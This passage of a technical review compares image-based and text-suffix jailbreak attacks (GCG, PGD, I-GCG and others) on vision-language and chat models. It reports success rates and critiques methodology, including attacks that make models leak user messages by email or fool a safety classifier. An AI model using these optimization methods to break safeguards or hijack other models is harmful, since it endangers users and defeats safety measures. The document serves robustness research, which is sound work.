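### Why a lower loss did not help everywhere

The 16/255 image had a lower loss than the text, yet it did worse on disinformation and no better on overall toxicity. This can happen because the loss only measures how likely the model is to produce 66 particular insults when given no request.

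The loss predicted attack success well for output that resembles those insults. The text attack had the highest loss of the five attacks and the lowest rate of identity attacks, both on the 40 instructions and on RealToxicityPrompts. Its continuations contained more profanity than the 16/255 image's but fewer attacks on groups of people. Disinformation and violence resemble the 66 sentences less, and success in those categories depends on how the model generalizes, which the optimizer did not measure.

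An input can also make a model both more toxic and less useful to the attacker. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, repeated the image attack on MiniGPT-4 and found that it weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. In one example, the model answered a request for malicious software with a rant against humanity. A human judge looking for the requested content would count that as a failed attack.

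This may be what happened with the text attack on violence requests, which often ask for a practical guide that abusive text doesn't provide. But the images were optimized on the same loss and raised compliance on violence to 80% or more, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation. It would help to know whether the failed answers were refusals or rants, but Qi and colleagues don't report this.

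The baseline may also explain part of the drop from 50.1% to 24.0%. It had a harmless image in the 32 positions that the text attack filled with optimized tokens instead. Vicuna may refuse more requests about violence when there is no image, or when 32 random tokens precede the request. Qi and colleagues tested neither condition, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the optimized tokens caused.

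### How far the images generalized

Both attacks were universal, but only the images raised compliance in every category. None of the 66 sentences was chosen as an example of disinformation or criminal advice, but every image raised the success rate on both. The text attack generalized to disinformation but not to violence.

Qi and colleagues also tested the images, but not the text, on 1,000 more prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of the answers with a clean image and 20.7% to 24.7% with the attack images. The flagged answers included some about self-harm, a subject the 66 sentences didn't cover. This supports the claim that the images generalize, although a flagged answer doesn't necessarily do what the prompt asked.

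RealToxicityPrompts is weaker evidence for universality because most of its prompts are already toxic. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) classed 71% of them as explicitly toxic, compared with 1.5% of the requests in AdvBench, the set of harmful instructions published with GCG. When they started a model's answer with highly toxic text, about 20% of the continuations were harmful even with a clean image. They argue that an image trained on the 66 sentences mainly helps the model continue text that is already toxic.

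Their own measurements support this better for one model than for the other. Kim and colleagues trained images on the same sentences and had GPT-4o judge the answers. On LLaVA-1.5, the image raised the success rate from 27.9% to 53.4% on RealToxicityPrompts but only from 9.2% to 15.9% on AdvBench. On InstructBLIP, which like MiniGPT-4 contains a frozen Vicuna-13B, the gain was larger on AdvBench (14.3% to 48.3%) than on RealToxicityPrompts (24.0% to 43.6%). Scores from the toxicity classifiers changed little on AdvBench for either model, but they are a poor measure of success there because instructions for a crime can be politely worded.

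The same method backfired on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) optimized an image on the 66 sentences for this model and tested it on the same model. Compliance fell from 18.4% without an attack to 1.0% on the SafeBench benchmark, and from 26.2% to 5.4% on MM-SafetyBench. Image attacks, like text attacks, can therefore reduce compliance below the baseline, at least when the loss used to optimize the image contains no requests.

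### Whether a better text search would close the gap

Qi and colleagues' comparison matched the common intuition that images are easier to attack than text, but they pointed out that no theory guarantees this and that better discrete optimization might narrow the gap. They kept these caveats in the version published in 2024.

By then GCG had overtaken AutoPrompt. The later versions of the paper cite GCG but still use AutoPrompt for the text attack, so the study doesn't show how image attacks compare with GCG.

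Wang and colleagues ran GCG on MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B and built an image attack that used GCG's loss, which targets a compliant opening to each request. They trained both attacks on 66 AdvBench requests, then judged the answers by hand on 100 unseen AdvBench requests and on the 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues had written. The overall rates below again assume that the 40 instructions split into 13, 9, 15 and 3.

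| Attack | 100 unseen AdvBench requests | Violence/crime | X-risk | All 40 instructions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 57.3% | 33.3% | 46.0% |
| GCG suffix | 50.0% | 57.3% | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| Image, GCG's loss | 83.0% | 84.0% | 6.7% | 68.0% |
| Image, loss on the 66 sentences | 64.0% | 85.3% | 60.0% | 81.5% |

When both were optimized on GCG's loss, the image succeeded on 83% of unseen requests and the suffix on 50%. The suffix also did worse on the requests it was trained on, at 68.2% compared with 89.4% for the image, so much of its weakness came from the optimization rather than from generalizing to new requests. On the 40 instructions, GCG's gain over the baseline was about as small as AutoPrompt's, although GCG didn't reduce compliance on violence.

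This comparison is less closely matched than the one by Qi and colleagues. The suffix came after the request and the image before it, GCG's usual suffix has 20 tokens against the image's 32 embeddings, and Wang and colleagues don't report the compute each attack used. They do show how much the loss matters within a single medium. The image trained on compliant openings, as in GCG's loss, did better on AdvBench (83% to 64%), while the image trained on insults did better on the 40 instructions. On X-risk, the image with GCG's loss fell well below the baseline, but the difference was only one harmful answer instead of five, out of 15. Wang and colleagues point out that this image's training requests, from AdvBench, were closer in theme to violence and crime.

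## Stronger text attacks on text-only models since July 2023

In June 2023, the best text attacks that Carlini and colleagues could find worked on Vicuna in at most 8% of cases. A month later, Zou and colleagues introduced the GCG attack and reported a single suffix that made Vicuna-7B comply with 98% of harmful requests that were not used to train the suffix.

### GCG on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, in two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second has 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task. Judging whether it had done so sometimes required a human.

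The comparison covered four optimizers, GCG, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, each optimizing 20 tokens for 500 steps, the usual settings for GCG. AutoPrompt tested as many candidates per step as GCG. GBDA and PEZ each ran 16 searches at once and kept the best result. PEZ, a 2023 method, runs gradient descent on embeddings but rounds them to real tokens before every pass through the model. The direct attacks covered 100 items from each part of AdvBench.

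| Model | Optimizer | Exact strings, direct | Requests, direct | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
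| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The Llama-2 results confirm the main part of Carlini and colleagues' conjecture, that a better text optimizer could break aligned models. With the same number of tokens and forward passes, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of unseen requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

The optimizer mattered less than the task on Vicuna, where even AutoPrompt got the model to comply with 95% of requests. Carlini and colleagues had tried to force a toxic phrase into a harmless conversation, whereas Zou and colleagues' requests were already harmful and the attack only had to prevent a refusal. Making the model produce exact strings is closer to the earlier task, and GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was large on that test (88% to 25%). The conjecture did not cover whether text would become as easy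 to attack as images, and Zou and colleagues ran no image attack.

Oddly, one shared suffix worked on 84% of unseen requests on Llama-2, while suffixes optimized separately for each request worked on only 56%. If the two sets of requests are about equally hard, working suffixes existed for most of the requests on which separate optimization failed, but 500 steps were too few to find them.

The suffixes also transferred to closed models. Zou and colleagues optimized several on Vicuna and Guanaco, another chat model derived from LLaMA, and tried them in turn on each closed model. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Longer optimization didn't always help, since in one run success on the closed models peaked about halfway through the search and then declined.

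### Reducing the number of steps

Much of the later work on GCG tried to use fewer candidate suffixes. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined three changes to GCG and called the result I-GCG. They added an admission of harmfulness to the target prefix, let the search replace several tokens per step, and started each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. They tested each change on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 AdvBench requests, checking answers first for refusal phrases, then with GPT-3.5, and finally by hand.

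| Change to GCG | Attack success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| New target prefix | 82% | 955 |
| Several tokens per step | 72% | 418 |
| Start from an earlier suffix | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The new target prefix raised the success rate most but nearly doubled the number of steps. Almost all of the reduction in steps came from the starting suffix, and the average of 55 steps doesn't count the search that produced that suffix. I-GCG also reached 100% on Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Mistral-7B, but GCG had already reached 92% to 98% on those models.

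Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, made GCG up to 1.5 times faster in measured running time and raised its success rate on Llama-2 from 54% to 74%. They did this by skipping positions where a swap was unlikely to help and changing several tokens at once. *TAO-Attack* reports 100% success on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, the same as I-GCG, so AdvBench no longer separates the best attacks on these 2023 models. Faster searches still seem possible, since Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, report higher success in less time for several GCG variants when the search explores many short paths instead of one long one.

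### Gradient descent on relaxed tokens

Gradient descent avoids GCG's compute-intensive testing of token swaps, but the results for GBDA and PEZ suggested that it didn't work on text. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that worked.

Like GBDA, their attack relaxes the choice of token by giving the model a weighted average of token embeddings at each suffix position and adjusting the weights. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. A gradient step usually breaks these rules, so the attack then projects the weights back onto the allowed values by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero.

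Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a gradient step leaves them with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.1 from each, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, and then removes the third token by setting its weight to zero. Over many steps, this removes almost the whole vocabulary. In one example on the Falcon model, about 10 of 65,000 tokens remained at each position. A second projection limits how evenly the weights can be spread.

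After every step, the attack converts the suffix to real text by picking the token with the largest weight at each position. It runs that text through the model and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far. The attack has therefore always tested the final suffix as real tokens.

GBDA calculates its weights with a softmax, which never gives any token a probability of zero. The mixtures it feeds to the model can be close to single tokens, but nothing in the method makes the underlying probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. The real tokens that GBDA draws at the end may therefore be quite different from those mixtures.

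On Vicuna-7B, with 60 seconds per request, PGD succeeded in 87% of cases, GCG in 83% and GBDA in 40%. Geisler and colleagues conclude that PGD matches GCG's strength up to ten times faster. The test somewhat favored PGD because they tuned it on Vicuna, ran 25 requests in parallel and divided the time by 25. They also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. At its measured speed, GCG completed only about 18 steps in a minute, so its 83% mostly reflects how easy Vicuna is to attack.

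### A better objective and harder models

A year later, the same group ran both attacks on more models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and its judge, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. GCG optimized 20 tokens over 500 steps, while PGD optimized 50 tokens over 5,000 steps. Each PGD step takes only about as much compute as four forward passes, so the whole PGD run took roughly a thirteenth of GCG's compute, ignoring PGD's longer input.

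They also tested an attack that samples the model's answers during the search, has a judge score how harmful they are, and raises the probability of the more harmful ones, instead of aiming for a fixed compliant opening.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | PGD, fixed opening | GCG, judged answers | PGD, judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 86% | 87% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 57% | 56% | 88% | 82% |
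| Gemma-1.1-7B | 63% | 54% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 17% | 56% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 57% | 73% | 69% |

With the fixed opening, PGD was about as strong as GCG on two models, weaker on two, and much stronger on Llama-3-8B. The claim that it matches GCG is true on average, but clearly not for Llama-2.

The new objective raised every success rate and doubled GCG's rate on Llama-3-8B. The search algorithm and suffix length stayed the same, so tests with the usual objective had missed much of the model's vulnerability. Circuit breakers are a defense that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content. On a version of Llama-3-8B with this defense, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%.

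The judge that guided GCG also graded the results, so the search may have exploited the judge's mistakes. PGD used a different judge for guidance and still gained 12 points on Llama-3-8B and about 30 on the larger Gemma, so exploiting those mistakes can't explain all of the improvement.

### Conflicting results for Llama 3

Published attack success rates for Llama-3-8B range from 0% to 100%. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) reported the 0% result in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, where they ran GCG as a baseline on a version of the model with weights compressed to 4 bits each. They ran it for at most an hour on each of 48 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and scored the results with the HarmBench judge. Without the compression, GCG succeeded 25% of the time.

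Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rate in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Their attack, I²-GCG, is a strengthened version of I-GCG. It broke Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on all 50 AdvBench requests they tried, although they judged success only by the absence of refusal phrases.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Requests | Budget | Judge | Attack success rate |
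|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 4-bit model | 48, JailbreakBench | 1 hour | HarmBench | 0% |
| GCG | 48, JailbreakBench | 1 hour | HarmBench | 25% |
| GCG | 200, HarmBench | 500 steps | HarmBench | 35% |
| GCG, judged answers | 200, HarmBench | 500 steps | HarmBench | 73% |
| I²-GCG | 50, AdvBench | Up to 500 steps | Refusal phrases | 100% |

The lenient judge probably accounts for some of the gap between 73% and 100%, but details of the attack also matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues tested several of these details on Llama-3-8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural text, using 100 steps. I²-GCG succeeded 88% of the time. Its success rate fell to 36% when they started every search from the same suffix instead of reusing earlier ones, and to 9% when they stopped checking that the model would split the final text into the same tokens the search had used. The attacker sends the suffix as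 a string, and a stray space can change how the model splits it. An experimenter who overlooks this could easily conclude that the model is robust when the attack has a bug.

GCG looks weakest on the larger Llama-3-70B, where Turbal and colleagues measured a 4.2% success rate, the same as for direct requests. But an hour is a short time to attack a model of this size. With 100 tokens per pass, even an A100 running at its peak speed could complete only about 150 standard GCG steps. The model was still vulnerable to text. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, reached 20.8% without access to the weights. GCG reached 68.8% on the compressed Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 4.2% for direct requests.

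The strongest results on newer models come from algorithms written by AI. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, started from 33 published attacks and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Each attack optimized a 30-token suffix on one harmful request, using up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. On 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new algorithm got the model to output the "safe" label 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for I-GCG, the best published method. I-GCG had reached a lower loss than the new algorithm on the training request but a much higher loss on the unseen requests, so its suffix was too specialized.

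The agents' algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama 3.3 model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents and other data. With 20 tokens and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the best of them forced it to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after tuning. One target was a classifier and the other had to output only a harmless word, so neither result is a jailbreak in the usual sense. But they show that text optimizers can control models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to resist such attacks.

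### Solutions that optimizers still miss

The agents developed some of these algorithms on a task with an easy solution. The attacker has 15 tokens to make the model output a random sequence of 10 tokens. A prompt that contains the sequence and asks the model to repeat it should work, but none of the published optimizers found such a prompt. On Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG ended with an average loss of 7.62 and I-GCG with 4.04. One agent, GPT-5.5, put the target sequence into the starting suffix, and its loss fell to 0.04. If these losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, a typical target token had a probability of about 0.05% with GCG and 96% with the shortcut.

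Discrete search still misses solutions that a person would think of almost immediately. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in ARCA three years earlier with a brute-force test.

Failed attacks are also weak evidence of robustness when a defense randomly alters the input. Models with three such defenses still refused 62% to 88% of requests under I²-GCG. Chen and colleagues think the randomness mainly disrupts the attack's search, because 20 free tokens should be enough to change what a request means. For a safety classifier with one of these defenses, they could prove protection against only about six changed tokens on average. The true robustness lies between that proven level and the level their attack could break.

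Most tests also allow adversarial tokens only at the end of the request. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports considerably higher success from spreading them through the prompt, so even a perfect suffix search could understate how well text attacks can work.

It isn't clear how much the gradient contributes to text attacks. Chen and colleagues removed it from their attack, and restoring it cut the success rate from 88% to 43%, though the three runs with gradients ranged from 4% to 82%. In the 2025 study by Geisler and colleagues, random swaps did worse than swaps chosen by gradient, but random swaps selected with the judge-based objective still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. On the random sequences in *Claudini*, however, the methods without gradients were among the worst. Gradients probably help, but a text attacker gets much of the benefit of white-box access from calculating each candidate's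 exact loss, whereas PGD on an image relies on the gradient for every step.

### The text attacks in older comparisons with images

*Claudini* also compared the published optimizers at equal compute, which shows how weak some of the text attacks in the image studies were. The table gives each attack's average loss on random target sequences across five models, with default settings. Each attack had 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly what a standard GCG run uses on a 7-billion-parameter model with such short inputs.

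| Optimizer | Average loss | Image study that used it |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 3.43 | |
| GCG | 4.43 | Wang and colleagues |
| PGD on relaxed tokens | 4.44 | |
| ARCA | 7.11 | Carlini and colleagues |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | Qi and colleagues |
| GBDA | 11.01 | Carlini and colleagues |
| PEZ | 11.21 | |

A model that assigned every token equal probability would have a loss of about 10 to 12, depending on its vocabulary, so GBDA and PEZ made almost no progress. This test used random sequences rather than jailbreaks, and some attacks ran without features designed for jailbreaking, but GCG, AutoPrompt and GBDA ranked in the same order as on Llama-2 in 2023.

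The gap Carlini and colleagues found, between 8% success for text attacks and 100% for image attacks, therefore reflects the weakness of ARCA and GBDA more than Vicuna's resistance to text attacks. Zou and colleagues did not repeat that task, but their GCG attack made Vicuna output 88% of target strings that averaged 16 tokens, while the toxic phrases in Carlini and colleagues' task had at most three.

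Replacing AutoPrompt with GCG might not be enough to close the gap between text and image attacks in Qi and colleagues' study. AutoPrompt reached a 98% success rate on Vicuna-7B when it targeted a compliant opening and its tokens came after the request. Qi and colleagues instead had it target insults and put its tokens before the request. Their image attack worked well under the same conditions, so images had an advantage there, but the conditions were unusually hard for text.

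Wang and colleagues used GCG, but their suffix had a success rate of only 50% on Vicuna-13B inside MiniGPT-4, against 83% for their image. Zou and colleagues got 98% on Vicuna-7B and found that suffixes made for it nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, so model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Stricter grading, MiniGPT-4's prompt format or a poorly tuned search could each have reduced the suffix's success rate. If the search was poorly tuned, a better suffix might have beaten the image.

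The image attack's compute advantage is more secure. Excluding the vision encoder, Carlini and colleagues' image attacks took the equivalent of at most 1,500 forward passes. A standard GCG run takes about 257,500, and a 5,000-step PGD search over relaxed tokens takes about 20,000. I-GCG averages 55 steps, or about 28,000 passes, plus the search for its starting suffix.

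## LLaVA with Llama-2: images against GCG suffixes of equal length

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, compared images with GCG suffixes on a version of LLaVA built from Llama-2-13B-Chat. Both attacks targeted the same weights and used the same training and test data. The best images jailbroke the model on 92% of unseen requests, and the suffix did so on 82%. The gap was far wider on two tasks that required an exact output. The image was about eight times as long as the suffix, although the two were supposed to be equally long.

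### One input for every prompt

All the attacks were universal. For each task, Bailey and colleagues took a set of prompts, paired each with the output they wanted, and used gradient descent to find one image that made all those outputs likely. They then tested the image on new prompts. For three of the tasks, they also ran a text attack for comparison.

In the jailbreak task, the model had to comply with harmful requests from AdvBench, and the training target was the usual compliant opening. In the fixed-string task, it had to answer every prompt with the same sentence directing the user to a malicious website. In the leak task, it had to copy the user's message into a command that emails it to the attacker. The prompts for the last two tasks were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 examples.

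For the text attack, Bailey and colleagues left LLaVA's image slot empty and used GCG to optimize a 32-token suffix, which they added to every prompt.

The jailbreaks were judged by hand on 100 held-out requests, and an answer counted as a success if the model made a reasonable effort to comply. The other two tasks used 1,000 held-out instructions and much stricter rules. In one, the output had to match a fixed string exactly, apart from spaces at either end. In the other, the model had to produce an email command that matched a template exactly, with the user's message somewhere in the body.

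| Input | Jailbreak | Fixed string | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Image, ε = 1/255 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Image, ε = 2/255 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 76% | 94% | 80% |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 92% | 99% | 73% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Image, unconstrained | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG, 32 tokens | 82% | 13.5% | 0% |

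### A narrow lead on jailbreaking

On the jailbreak task, GCG did better than images with budgets up to 4/255 and 8 to 10 points worse than images with budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. With 100 test requests, two equally good attacks would differ by 10 points or more by chance about one time in twenty. The images with moderate budgets were probably better than the suffix, but not by much.

GCG also beat the unconstrained image, by 82% to 64%. Bailey and colleagues consider the unconstrained attack the most relevant one for jailbreaking, because an attacker can upload any picture. They claim that text attacks "underperform" image attacks at budgets of 8/255 and above. This holds for the three such budgets they tested, but not for the unconstrained image.

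The unconstrained images' 64% success rate reflects their training more than the limits of image attacks. The unconstrained search could also have chosen any image within 8/255 of the photograph, so it could have found one that works 92% of the time. Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting. Late in training, their images made the model write the compliant opening and then stop, which fully satisfies the loss but gives the attacker nothing useful. GCG suffixes caused this less often. An attacker can avoid the problem by setting a perturbation budget or stopping training earlier, so 92% is the fairer figure for images.

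To decide when to stop, Bailey and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each image on 25 further requests during training and kept the best version. But 25 requests give a coarse measure, and GPT-3.5 may have accepted some of the empty openings.

### Does the gap grow with exactness?

At a budget of 32/255, the image beat GCG by 8 points on jailbreaking, 86.5 on the fixed string and 96 on the leak. The gap grew as the required output became more exact, although the scoring rule accounts for much of the gap on the fixed string.

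Most of the replies GCG obtained on that task contained the whole target sentence, followed by extra text. The average edit distance (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get the target) was 11.82, and the target has 58 characters. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, which accepted the target phrase anywhere in a reply, GCG would have succeeded more than half the time instead of 13.5% of the time.

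The extra text may come from a difference in the training targets. The overfitted jailbreak images made the model produce its end-of-reply marker right after the compliant opening, which suggests that the image targets included the marker. GCG's usual loss covers only the words of the target. If Bailey and colleagues kept that loss, the text search did not favor suffixes that made the model stop. This would explain why the model kept writing after the fixed string when given GCG suffixes, and also why GCG overfitted less on jailbreaking. They don't report whether the GCG targets included the marker, so a weaker search is an equally good explanation.

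GCG would still have failed the leak task under more lenient scoring. Its average edit distance there was 93.69, and the replies often contained pieces of the email command but never a complete one with the user's message inside. Unlike the fixed string, the correct output for the leak changes with every prompt, so the input has to make the model carry out a small procedure. Images at 8/255 also succeeded less often on the leak (73% of prompts) than on the fixed string (99%).

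The need for exact output may not be the main obstacle for text suffixes. In Zou and colleagues' direct attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, eliciting an exact string was no harder than eliciting compliance. The suffixes in *Image Hijacks* had to work for any prompt, and for the two exact tasks they also had to make the model ignore the user's request. Jailbreaking is easier because the request is already for the content the attacker wants.

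A fourth task, without a GCG baseline, suggests that text can exert this kind of control. Bailey and colleagues wrote a short prompt telling the model that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome, then trained images to imitate the prompt's effect. On 20 test questions, the prompt worked every time and the best image worked 85% of the time. This doesn't show that images are weaker, since they could hardly outdo the prompt they were trained to imitate. But it does show that a few dozen ordinary words can change the model's answers to a range of questions. A handwritten instruction might also have produced the fixed string or the email command, which would mean that GCG failed to find a solution that existed, but Bailey and colleagues didn't try one.

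### Thirty-two tokens against 256 embeddings

Bailey and colleagues write that they chose 32 tokens because LLaVA converts an image to that many tokens. That number is wrong. LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Liu and colleagues pass each square's features through one linear layer, which changes the size of the vectors but not their number. A 224 by 224 pixel image therefore becomes 16 × 16 = 256 embeddings.

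Bailey and colleagues don't state their image size, but their results fit a width of 224 pixels. In an experiment where the attack could change only a square patch of the image, they report that a patch 60 pixels wide covers 7% of the image and one 160 pixels wide covers 51%. LLaVA's *Model Zoo*, a list of the released versions, also gives the standard CLIP encoder for the Llama-2-13B-Chat model, not the 336-pixel one. At 336 pixels, the number of image tokens would be even higher. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives 576 for LLaVA-1.5, the next version.

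The figure of 32 may come from a different model. Bailey and colleagues also attacked InstructBLIP, which condenses each image with 32 learned queries (*Visual Funnel*, 2025). MiniGPT-4 also condenses each image to 32 embeddings, so the lengths in Qi and colleagues' comparison did match.

The image thus had eight times as many positions as the suffix. More positions can help text attacks considerably, as they did for ARCA in the brute-force test on GPT-2. Nobody has reported how well GCG works on this model with a 256-token suffix. It might need many more steps, since each step changes only one token.

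The patch experiment gives a rough idea of how images perform with less room. A patch 60 pixels wide overlaps 25 to 36 of the encoder's squares, depending on its position, which is close to 32. An image with such a patch in a fixed place forced the exact string 95% of the time, compared with 13.5% for GCG. On the leak task it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG. The match is imperfect because the encoder mixes information between squares, so a small patch can influence all 256 embeddings. Still, extra room probably doesn't explain the images' lead on the fixed string, though it may explain much of their lead on the leak task.

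### Training time and GCG's settings

Bailey and colleagues trained each fixed-string image for at most 12 hours on one A100 GPU and give no separate limit for the other two tasks. For GCG, they say only that they tried a range of settings and reported the best results. They do not give the training time, number of steps or number of candidates, even in the appendix, so readers cannot tell whether the two attacks had equal compute.

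By a rough calculation, if GCG also had 12 hours, an A100 at peak speed would complete about 400 steps, fewer than the usual 500. This assumes a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 tokens per pass, and 512 candidates and 25 prompts per step, which comes to about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per step. The image attack needs about 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs per prompt, including the 256 image embeddings, so in the same time it could process nearly 500,000 prompts, or the whole Alpaca dataset about nine times.

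If both attacks had equal time, the image would have won partly because its optimization steps are much faster. That speed is an advantage for an attacker, but it would also mean that GCG's low scores on the exact tasks might have improved with a longer run.

Bailey and colleagues also don't say how they adapted GCG to universal use, for instance whether they added the training prompts gradually, as Zou and colleagues did. Their search seems reasonably well tuned for jailbreaking, since 82% is close to the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for a universal suffix on the text-only Llama-2-7B-Chat. There is no earlier result to compare with for the fixed string or the leak. Those tasks had tens of thousands of varied training prompts, and GCG could feasibly test each candidate on only a few of them at a time, so a swap that helped on those few may not have helped on the rest.

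### How much of Llama-2's safety training was left

According to the *Model Zoo*, LLaVA's developers took Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had already aligned, and fine-tuned all of it for one pass over 80,000 examples of visual instructions. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning had undone some of the safety training, because the model complied with 4% of harmful requests when shown an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower.

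*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested nearly the same procedure on the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat. One pass over LLaVA's instruction data raised the share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 0% to 18.8%. Harmless text-only instructions had a similar effect, raising the share to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. The damage seems to come more from further fine-tuning without safety examples than from vision itself.

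Plain requests are a poor guide to how a model holds up under attack, so the model may have changed more than the 4% baseline suggests. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with the Vicuna model it came from. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, but when the requests carried a jailbreak suffix, it rose from 49.8% to 74.2%. In a variant trained with a lighter form of fine-tuning, removing harmful examples from the visual training data lowered compliance with the suffixed requests from 82.7% to 63.3%, still well above the original Vicuna.

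Both attacks targeted the same weakened model, so the comparison is still valid for LLaVA, but neither success rate applies to Llama-2-13B-Chat as Meta released it. The weakening may also have hidden a difference between the attacks, because a mediocre attack can score nearly as well as a strong one if refusals are easy to overcome. This problem affects the two exact tasks less, since success there depends on controlling the output and hardly at all on overcoming a refusal.

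## Llama-2 inside MiniGPT-4: turning an image attack back into text

MiniGPT-4, unlike LLaVA, has a version that leaves Llama-2-7B-Chat as Meta released it. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren et al., 2024) reports a single image that made this version comply with 92% of unseen requests. The researchers then replaced the image's embeddings with real word tokens and tried the resulting text on Llama-2 alone. One such text worked on about 30% of unseen requests, and for 93% of those requests, at least one of 20 texts worked.

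### One image for 25 requests

The image attack used the same loss as GCG. PGD started from a plain gray picture and could change the pixels without limit. Niu and colleagues tried both direct attacks and a universal attack optimized on 25 AdvBench requests, as Zou and colleagues had done with GCG. The last row gives GCG's results on Llama-2 for comparison.

| Attack | Direct | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 unseen requests |
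|---|---|---|---|
| Image, MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2 | 77.5% | 88% | 92% |
| Same, image placed after the request | 78% | 88% | 93% |
| Image, MiniGPT-v2 (also uses Llama-2) | 77% | 92% | 92% |
| GCG suffix, Llama-2 alone | 56% | 88% | 84% |

It made almost no difference whether the image came before or after the request. For ARCA's text attack on LLaMA, position had mattered enormously.

The universal image did better on unseen requests than separate images did on the requests they were made for, the same odd pattern as with GCG. Niu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are closely related and so easier to solve together. One plausible mechanism is overfitting. With a single request, PGD can lower the loss by making its particular target words likely, and the model may still stop or refuse after writing them. The targets for 25 requests have little in common except their compliant first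 words, so the best way to lower the summed loss may be to make the model more willing to comply in general. The universal search may also have used more compute, but the main text doesn't give the number of steps for either attack.

As with GCG, most failures of the direct attack probably occurred because the search missed a solution that existed. The universal image was among those it could have chosen.

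The image's lead over GCG, 92% to 84%, is less secure. With 100 requests each, two equally good attacks would differ by that much about one time in twelve. The scoring was also lenient, because Niu and colleagues counted any relevant answer as a success, even one that only repeated or rephrased the request. They don't break down the 92% by type of answer, but they do for a test of two images optimized on several versions of MiniGPT-4 and tried on MiniGPT-v2. For 59% of requests, at least one image succeeded. Only 25% of requests produced a direct harmful answer, while 15% produced a partial answer mixed with a description of the picture and 19% produced a restatement of the request.

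### One perturbation for many pictures

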